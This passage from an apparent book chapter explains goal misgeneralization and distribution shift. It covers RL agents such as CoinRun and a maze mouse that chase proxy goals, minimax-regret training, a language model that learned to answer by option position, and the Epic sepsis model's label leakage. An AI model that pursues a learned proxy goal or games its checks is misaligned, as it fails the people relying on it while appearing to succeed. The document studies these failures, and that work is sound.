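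A food company that explained obesity by saying that humans evolved to crave sugar and fat might well be right about the craving, but its product developers can also measure that craving and use it. *The Evolutionary Misfit*, which endorses mismatch as an explanation of chronic disease, concludes that measures aimed at whole populations can do more than advice to individuals. In Samoa, obesity has risen along with imports of cheap, high-calorie food, so such measures would have to start with those imports.

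## Maze-running agents that learn the wrong goal

Nobody can rerun human evolution under different conditions to see whether obesity still appears, but researchers can change one of a small AI system's training conditions and train it again. Several groups have done this with agents that play simple video games. In these experiments, serious harm required both a change in the environment and a wrong learned goal.

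### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2021) gave the first demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to repeat whatever earned reward. In one of the games, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The game generates its levels at random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

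In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Going right had earned exactly as many points in training as getting the coin, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

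To test what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues gave some levels an end wall that it could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but this one kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization, but describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. The wall test suggests that it had learned to go right instead. As with the insects at the lamp, knowing that the conditions had changed was not enough to identify the mechanism.

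Randomly placing the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often in the test.

Another of the experiments is less clearly a failure. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. That is a failure only if the designers cared about shape and not color, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

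Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to the products of evolution. Natural selection favors genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. The comparison is loose, because nobody intended humans to maximize their descendants, whereas the designers of the CoinRun agents did want them to get the coin.

### A definition that includes ability

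Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, proposed a definition that applies to any learning system. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it amounts to doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things are true in the new situation:

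1. The system is capable of achieving the intended goal.
2. Its behavior is not consistent with that goal.
3. Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

The definition does not require the system to want anything or to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues had asked only whether an agent acted in a goal-directed way and earned little reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally defined how low the reward had to be.

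One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows why ability belongs in the definition. An agent in a simulated 3D world earned points for visiting colored spheres in the right order and lost points for visiting them in the wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed that partner skillfully around the obstacles, losing points as it went, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. "It had never seen this before" would accurately explain either result, but would not distinguish between them.

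The definition also excludes misspecified objectives. The sphere agent earned points only for visiting the spheres in the right order, so its reward was correct, but its training was consistent with more than one goal.

It can be hard to tell which problem a real product has. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have seen few harmful questions in training and so learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first. If they preferred harmful answers to unhelpful ones, the training rewarded the wrong thing, and unfamiliar questions had little to do with it. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. A company in that position could blame either the unusual question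 or its own instructions to raters, and the answer alone would be consistent with both explanations.

### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of such examples. Its main example is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal that nearly always calls for the same behavior as "go to the cheese".

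Let π be a policy, a complete rule for how the mouse moves, and let θ be a particular maze. V(π; θ) is the average return the policy earns in that maze under the true goal, with quicker routes earning more. V′(π; θ), which is never used to train the mouse, is the average return the policy would earn there if the reward were for reaching the corner.

A maze is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes V′(π; θ) also maximizes V(π; θ). When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training there can never discourage a mouse from seeking the corner. A maze where walls seal off the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy earns zero reward.

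A maze is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return by more than C:

V(π; θ) < max V(·; θ) − C.

Here "max V(·; θ)" is the return of the best policy for that maze. If the cheese is in the middle, a mouse can go straight to the corner, stay there and earn nothing.

The environment changes in how common C-distinguishing mazes are. They make up a share α of training mazes and a larger share β of deployment mazes, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

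### How a wrong goal survives training

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training mazes. In practice it finds one that is only close to the best, within some margin ε. With all returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and satisfies both of these conditions:

V(π; training) ≥ max V(·; training) − ε

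V(π; deployment) < max V(·; deployment) − βC.

In words, a mouse that always seeks the corner can pass as well trained and then lose more than βC on average in deployment.

The proof follows from how much return the policy loses by seeking the corner. It loses none in non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1, the entire return, in each distinguishing maze. The average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the margin. In deployment, the policy loses more than C in a share β of the mazes.

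Suppose that 1 percent of training mazes are distinguishing. Ignoring the cheese then lowers the average training reward by at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so a developer who accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best could accept this one. If 90 percent of deployment mazes are distinguishing, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each, ignoring the cheese lowers the average deployment reward by more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

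The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. The policy a system learns also depends on which one its design makes easier to learn. If no training maze distinguishes the goals, α is zero and even perfect optimization does not protect against learning the wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related proof that training may produce a capable agent with the wrong goal if it does not distinguish that goal from the right one.

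### Training on the mazes that go worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train for small regret instead of a high average. Regret is the gap between what a policy earns in a maze and what the best policy would earn there:

G(π; θ) = max V(·; θ) − V(π; θ).

In minimax regret training, an adversary searches for the mix of mazes where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent learns to minimize that regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has little regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps moving the cheese out of the corner until the mouse learns to follow it.

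Theorem 2 says that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then

V(π; deployment) ≥ max V(·; deployment) − ε,

whatever mix of the possible mazes turns up in deployment. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze and has no regret anywhere. The lowest achievable worst case is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it can lose no more than ε on any mix. In the example, the corner-seeking mouse has a worst-case regret above 0.8, so a margin of 0.01 rules it out. Any policy that passes loses at most 0.01 in deployment, even though 90 percent of the mazes there are distinguishing.

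Choosing mazes by high regret rather than simply by low return matters. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that chose the mazes with the lowest return, about 80 percent of the mazes it collected had cheese that the mouse could not reach, and the agents did not learn to handle even ordinary mazes.

### The experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested how closely existing training methods match the theory, using three games on a 13-by-13 grid. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-boxes game described earlier. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. They tested each agent on 256 mazes from a generator that made mostly distinguishing ones.

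With ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes, agents pursued the proxy goal in the corner and keys games until about 10 percent of the training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1 percent was enough to prevent this, so the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. Agents that missed the cheese in the corner and dish games still did well on the proxy goal, which shows that they had not merely become incompetent.

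The regret-based methods trained more often on mazes with high estimated regret. All of them succeeded in the corner game when distinguishing mazes made up 1 percent of the training mix. The most advanced method also edited mazes to make similar new ones. When it had exact figures for the best possible return, it succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, including one distinguishing maze in 100,000. A variant whose edits could move the cheese freely worked even when the original training mix had no distinguishing mazes.

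The exact best return is seldom known outside such small games. When the same method used estimates based on the agent's own best scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. The agent rarely gets high scores by chance in that game's distinguishing mazes, so the estimates made those mazes look less promising than they were.

Longer ordinary training was not a good substitute for the regret-based methods. In the dish game, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training prevented less misgeneralization than most regret-based methods did within 200 million. But the regret-based methods spend extra time looking for useful mazes. In the two cheese games they took about 80 minutes per run, compared with 40 for ordinary training, and a doubling like that would add noticeably to the cost of training a large system.

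The results also depended on how the input showed the dish. The researchers had deliberately made it conspicuous by showing its position in six layers of the image, while the cheese had one. When the dish also had one layer, all the methods, including ordinary training, were fairly robust even with few distinguishing mazes.

### Two causes of one loss

The worked example can be set out as a table of average losses, in which the cheese-seeking mouse always takes the best route:

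| | 1% of mazes distinguishing | 90% of mazes distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that seeks the cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse that seeks the corner | at most 0.01 | more than 0.72 |

Keeping the deployment mazes like the training mazes would remove nearly all of the loss, and giving the mouse the right goal would remove all of it. Nearly all of the loss requires both the shift and the wrong goal, so it cannot be divided into a percentage caused by each.

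A developer who says "the mazes changed" is therefore right, and could support this by showing that the mouse did well before the change. But the same change does not harm a mouse that seeks the cheese. The reward was not at fault either, because both kinds of training reward only the cheese. The two kinds differ in how they weigh success in common mazes against failure in rare ones, and the developer chooses that weighting.

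The corner-seeking mouse is able to run a maze, unlike the system in the earlier error-rate example, which was bad at unusual cases. More practice with the cheese in the corner would make the mouse faster at reaching the corner, even when the cheese is somewhere else.

AI developers can address a mismatch by changing either the system or its environment, whereas practical remedies in medicine mostly change the environment because nobody can retrain the body.

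### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 does not require the developer to know the proxy goal or which mazes would expose it. The adversary is supposed to find the particular failure, which weakens the excuse that nobody could have thought of it.

The method does require distinguishing mazes for training. These are easy to supply in a game but much harder to supply for a product whose users do things that no simulator covers. The method also needs a reliable reward in those mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare cases. If the scoring mistakenly gave points for reaching an empty corner, the adversary would measure no regret there, and training would not correct the mouse's habit. The guarantee is also weaker when the agent cannot observe everything that matters about its situation.

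Where developers cannot train an agent on situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, they might have it ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, using a second agent trained on randomly placed coins as the mentor. Help improved the results, but agents that asked when they were unsure what to do did worse than agents that asked at random moments. The unsure agents mostly asked at the far right wall, after they had already passed the coin.

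### A wrong goal or a missing ability

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes the evidence for goal misgeneralization as weak. All the examples Hadshar found came from demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and testing, and none had harmed anyone. Researchers could observe only what the systems did, so they could not be sure that a system had learned any goal.

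Hadshar also argues that goal misgeneralization is often hard to tell from capability failure in realistic settings. One example is a system that learned in training to treat tumors photographed next to a ruler as malignant. It could be described as competently pursuing the goal of finding rulers, or as unable to diagnose cancer. Patients would be equally badly off either way, and a hospital that tested the system on varied images would probably reject it for poor accuracy without asking about its goals.

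This objection applies even to CoinRun. Trinh and colleagues trained a helper program to decide when the CoinRun agent should get advice. When the helper received the game's images, it triggered requests for advice 11.4 percent of the time with the coin in view and never when the coin was absent. When it received only the agent's internal processing of those images, it triggered requests less often with the coin in view (6.1 percent) than without it (13.4 percent). Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. An agent that cannot recognize a coin arguably lacks part of the ability to fetch one. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether the agent has that ability depends on whether a little tuning would fix the problem, so the best-known case of goal misgeneralization may be less clear-cut than it seems.

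Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable a path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got lost. But they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments.

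The causal argument holds despite this objection. Whether we describe the mouse as having the wrong goal or as relying on the wrong cue, it learned something in training that did harm only after the shift, and different training would have prevented that harm. The choice of description matters more for predicting what the system will do next, because a system that competently pursues a goal can do more damage than one that is stuck.

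### Later evidence on learned goals

Some later work suggests that describing agents as having goals does help predict their behavior, at least in mazes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors, then had each agent choose between objects in 276 unfamiliar pairs. A simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object it would favor in 89.7 percent of the other pairs. Preferences from a first round of training often persisted after a second round with a different target. Brown and Young could also predict much of the behavior from the sequence of training alone, so an agent's behavior in a new maze partly reflects its developers' earlier decisions about training.

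For language models, the picture is less tidy. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate ability from pursuit by measuring a model's skills on subtasks and then checking whether it uses them on the whole task. Most models did not fully do so. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask instead whether a model makes the same mistake every time. They divide its error into two parts:

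error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a consistent tendency toward a particular wrong result, as a wrong goal would produce. Variance is inconsistency between attempts at the same task. In models from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That prediction extrapolates a long way from models that newer ones have since overtaken, and even a small share of bias can include some very harmful consistent errors. High bias does not prove a wrong goal either, since a model may get something wrong every time because it lacks the knowledge. But the method lets investigators examine a failure by rerunning the same task many times, in addition to looking for a change in conditions.

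*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a direct counterpart of CoinRun for language models. The correct answer to every multiple-choice training question was "A", and the model learned to choose by position. Despite the title, this is goal misgeneralization in the sense used here, because training rewarded only correct answers. The researchers put the pattern there on purpose. A developer who did so by accident could truthfully say that the correct answers to customers' questions were in different positions, but shuffling the options before training would have removed the shortcut.

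## A hospital sepsis model and the tests for distribution shift

The Epic Sepsis Model has scored patients in American hospitals since 2018, and researchers have explained its failures in two different ways. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often cannot be sure that a patient is developing sepsis. Epic Systems, whose software many hospitals use for medical records, built the model to warn doctors sooner. Several times an hour, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

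Some researchers have blamed the model's poor performance on changes in the patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the model also did poorly at the same hospital before the pandemic. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan coauthored papers making each of these points, and both could be partly right.

### More alerts during the pandemic

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) used the model as their main example of dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that the University of Michigan's hospital had to deactivate the model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, which they attributed to changes in patients' demographic characteristics during the pandemic. They also said that the shift had "fundamentally altered the relationship between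 fevers and bacterial sepsis". The demographic change is a shift in P(x), and the change in the relationship between fevers and sepsis is a shift in P(y|x). The letter gives no figures for either change, or for the model's accuracy before or during the pandemic.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), published four months later, compared alerts before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. Three weeks before, 953 of 10,159 patients set off an alert on an average day, or 9 percent. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 21 percent. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients. The fall in the number of patients would have raised the rate to 14 percent even if the number of alerts had stayed at 953. The rest of the rise came from a 43 percent increase in alerts.

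Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct, so the surge could mean that the model was failing or that hospitals had filled up with people whose organs really were at risk. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Even accurate alerts might have been unhelpful, since hospitals had designed their sepsis responses mainly for bacterial infections.

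*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites later research in which the model distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about as well among people with COVID-19 as among others, despite the large difference in alerts. This counts against the idea that the pandemic made the scores much less informative. Alerts can still rise sharply when scores remain informative. If everyone's score rises by the same amount, the patients stay in the same order, but many more of them cross a fixed threshold.

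The deactivation was also temporary. Michigan was using the original model for alerts again before it switched to a new version in late 2024.

### Poor accuracy before the pandemic

Singh, Andrew Wong and other researchers at Michigan had meanwhile tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 6, 2018, and October 20, 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. All of them predated the pandemic, so COVID-19 cannot explain the results.

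Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.62 to 0.64).

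At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, 18 percent of the total. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The alerts were most valuable for patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. The model identified 183 of them, about one in every 38 flagged hospitalizations.

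This result rules out the pandemic as the cause, but another shift could still be responsible. Epic developed the model with data from three unnamed health care organizations that did not include Michigan. Fierce Healthcare quotes an editorial published with the study, which said that a model can succeed in one setting or period but not in another, and that this seemed to have happened here. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* similarly draws a lesson about shift between the development and deployment populations.

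The comparison alone does not support that lesson, because Epic and the Michigan researchers studied different patients and also used different definitions of sepsis and of when it began.

### What Epic trained the model to predict

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh says this in effect trained the model to predict the cases that clinicians had noticed, at the moment they noticed them. Clinicians most need a warning in the cases they would otherwise miss.

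The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order enters the patient's record, and at 12:20 the model raises the patient's score. At 12:55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation would credit the model with a 35-minute warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first. This timing is realistic, because Kamran and colleagues found that the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before patients met the criteria. Researchers call the problem label leakage, because information about the correct answer leaks into the inputs.

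To find out how much of the model's accuracy depended on clinicians, Kamran and colleagues analyzed 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated its accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
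| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered relevant tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the sepsis criteria. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) points out that data produced by clinicians' actions can make a model very accurate but be recorded too late to help.

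But some of the drop occurs because less information is available about any patient early in a hospital stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The lack of early data may therefore account for more than half of the decline. The remaining 0.06 is consistent with Epic's model relying on clinicians' suspicions, which the researchers consider likely but do not claim to have proved.

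If Singh's description is right, the model had a misspecified objective. Hospitals wanted a warning before clinicians had noticed anything, but training rewarded the model for agreeing with what clinicians had already noticed. This problem would have existed even without distribution shift, at the three organizations that supplied the training data. Adding data from Michigan labeled the same way would not have corrected it.

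### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Fierce Healthcare, a company representative said the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. The representative said the threshold was low, which suited a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, and that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses better. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see its formula and inputs.

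The argument about the threshold is weak. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan used 6. The model missed 67 percent of cases at that threshold, and a higher one would have missed more. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold at all, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients.

Epic's model had better results in a randomized trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. MetroHealth reported that emergency patients whose clinicians had access to the warnings received antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of the hospital than those who received usual care. Because the trial was randomized, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the benefit. An alert that only repeats one clinician's suspicion may still be useful if it gets a pharmacist to act. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study at another institution in which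 the model did not speed up antibiotics.

The University of Michigan summarizes Singh's view of Epic's analysis as "Epic isn't wrong" and says they disagree about the definition and timing of sepsis.

### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. The company now trains it to predict sepsis under Sepsis-3, a common research definition, and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive evaluation and covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the study counted only scores from before clinicians seemed to recognize sepsis. The new version's performance therefore depends much less than the old one's on clinicians having already recognized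 sepsis.

False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within 12 hours.

The four-system study also ran the old version on the same patients, and the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the systems. The researchers used one definition of sepsis throughout, so the difference must come from the hospitals and their patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. These two studies are the best evidence that the setting contributed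 to the old version's poor results.

A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians the scores. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they applied. Two published AUROCs could therefore differ by 0.09 solely because the studies defined sepsis differently.

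Dutta and colleagues conclude that the new version's performance did not significantly degrade when they kept only scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis. Their results for blood cultures and antibiotics under the Sepsis-3 definition are consistent with this. But when they kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use to assess sepsis, the AUROC under that definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model may still rely partly on clinicians' suspicions. Sepsis-3 counts only patients for whom somebody eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so none of these evaluations can measure how well the model works for patients whose sepsis everyone missed.

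The second version's improvement may have come more from its new target or new kind of model than from local adjustment, which would weaken the case that the old version suffered mainly from a shift between hospitals. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version without local adjustment on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system, near Boston, and still found an AUROC of 0.86. That is as good as the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported to the four-system researchers. However, a comparison between different hospitals cannot settle whether the new target or model helped more than the local data.

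Tuttle and colleagues also show how much the AUROC depends on the method of evaluation. The AUROC of 0.86 uses each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead tested, hour by hour, whether the model predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and about 4 percent of alerts were correct. Other evaluations of individual predictions found higher figures, so 0.62 is not typical, but none of the difference between 0.86 and 0.62 comes from a change in patients.

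According to Epic, 95 health care organizations used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original. A medical journal had already described the original's weaknesses by then.

### Splitting up a rise in errors

Statisticians can estimate how much each kind of change contributed to a drop in performance. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide the drop into parts due to a changed mix of familiar cases, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and cases that were rare or absent in training. They open with Epic's model as an example of a system that does worse in use, but they apply their method to other data.

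The difficulty is that nobody can compare how a system handles a kind of case before and after release if that kind of case appears in only one of the two. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared mix, which gives weight to the kinds of cases that are common in both. If p(x) is how often a case of kind x appears in training and q(x) is how often it appears in use, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

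p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

A kind of case that makes up 10 percent of both sets gets a weight of 0.05. If it makes up 10 percent of cases in use but only 0.1 percent in training, it gets about 0.001, a fiftieth as much. There are too many kinds of cases to count, so the researchers train a second program to predict whether each case came from training or from use. The cases it cannot confidently sort are the ones common to both sets.

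Let R(x) be the system's error rate on cases of kind x under the relation between inputs and outcomes that held in training, and let R′(x) be its error rate under the relation that holds in use. The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

1. Changed mix: average of R over the shared mix − average of R over the training mix
2. Changed relation: average of R′ over the shared mix − average of R over the shared mix
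3. Unfamiliar cases: average of R′ over the mix in use − average of R′ over the shared mix

When the three are added together, the intermediate averages cancel. What remains is the error in use minus the error in training.

Suppose a system's error rate was 10 percent in training and is 25 percent in use. The developer reweights the training cases to match the new mix, as far as training contained such cases, and the error rate becomes 13 percent. Shift does not explain the original 10 percentage points. The changed mix accounts for 3 points of the rise, and the other 12 come from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, from unfamiliar cases, or from both.

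Separating the 12 points requires cases from use for which somebody has established the correct answer. Suppose the system gets 20 percent of those wrong when they are weighted to the same shared mix:

| Cases | Error rate | Points added | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases, original mix | 10% | 10 | No shift |
| Training cases, shared mix | 13% | 3 | Changed mix |
| Cases from use, shared mix | 20% | 7 | Changed relation |
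| Cases from use, actual mix | 25% | 5 | Unfamiliar cases |

A developer who says "the system met cases it had never seen" has explained 5 of the 25 points. Each part calls for a different remedy. Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the training data if the mix has changed, and collecting examples of unfamiliar cases if those caused the drop. If the relation has changed, the developer may need newly labeled data or an input that nobody had recorded. Cai and colleagues trained a program to predict employment using data on people in West Virginia, and its accuracy fell from 70 to 61 percent in Maryland. The reason could be that Maryland has more people who are hard to classify, or that similar people have different chances of having a job there.

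The method requires choosing a shared mix, and another reasonable choice would divide the points somewhat differently, although Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on it. The line between a changed mix and unfamiliar cases is also partly arbitrary.

A more serious problem for the sepsis dispute is that the formula does not separate a change in the world from a change in the definition of a correct answer. If Epic counts billing codes and Michigan counts clinical criteria, the same patient may have sepsis in one dataset and not in the other, and the calculation will show a changed relation. The gap between Epic's AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 therefore does not measure distribution shift. To measure it, researchers would have to score both groups of patients by the same definition and use an ordinary error rate, because AUROC compares pairs of patients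 and is not an average over individual cases.

### Nearly every patient is new

A developer without such figures can always excuse a failure by saying that the case was "outside the training data", but this is true of almost every case when a model uses enough input variables.

With a single input, such as temperature, a new patient is inside the range of past patients if their temperature lies between the lowest and highest on record. With two inputs, each past patient is a dot on a sheet of paper, and the range is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the dots. Mathematicians call this area the convex hull. It exists for any number of inputs, and every point inside it is a weighted average of past cases. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue from theory and experiments that with more than about 100 inputs,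 new cases almost never fall inside the hull.

Yes-or-no inputs make the reason easy to see. If past patients gave different answers to a question, their weighted average on that question is a fraction. A new patient's answers are all yes or no, so the patient is inside the hull only if some past patient gave the same answer to every question. The second version of Epic's model has 66 inputs. If all of them were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2⁶⁶, or about 74 quintillion, possible sets of answers. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 hospital visits. Most real inputs are measurements, and many are correlated, so actual patients vary less freely than this. But even in 64 dimensions, *Over-parameterization (2022)* finds that classifying images requires going outside the hull.

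An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx) (2020)* points out that new cases fall outside the hull even without distribution shift, when they come from the same source as the training data. This happens because most of a high-dimensional space is near its edge. In a cube with 100 dimensions, a central cube with sides 90 percent as long contains only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.003 percent.

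Novelty in this sense therefore cannot explain a failure, because the system handles most new patients correctly, and they were outside the range of past patients too. To explain why it failed with some of them, a developer needs to find a feature that the failures have and the successes mostly lack. Without one, the claim that novelty caused the failures cannot be refuted, just as the thrifty gene hypothesis cannot be refuted if its defenders can always propose another place or period in which the gene was useful.

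A developer might object that "outside the training data" means very different from it, not outside its convex hull. That is reasonable. *Over-parameterization* finds that the distance outside the hull is limited, so it makes sense to ask how far away a case is, and Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that the hull is a doubtful guide to how well a system will do. But the developer then has to specify how to measure the difference, preferably before looking at which cases failed. Finlayson and colleagues' checklist for hospitals includes new scanners, software updates, mergers, seasons, billing incentives and even a celebrity's diagnosis. These are sensible things to monitor, but at any large hospital at least one of them will have changed recently, so finding a change after a failure proves little.

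### What a developer must show

To make a meaningful claim of distribution shift, a developer has to say what changed and relative to which data. They also have to show that the system worked, by the same definition of success, on cases that resemble its training data but were not part of it. Errors should then be more common among cases with the named difference than among otherwise similar cases without it. The developer should also give the size of the effect, so that customers know how many errors would have happened without the shift.

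A study of intensive care patients comes close to this standard. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on admissions from 2008 to 2010 and tested on both that period and 2017 to 2019. For every 100 later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its earlier performance. The study states its reference period and measures the drop in performance, but researchers would still have to find out what had changed between the two periods.

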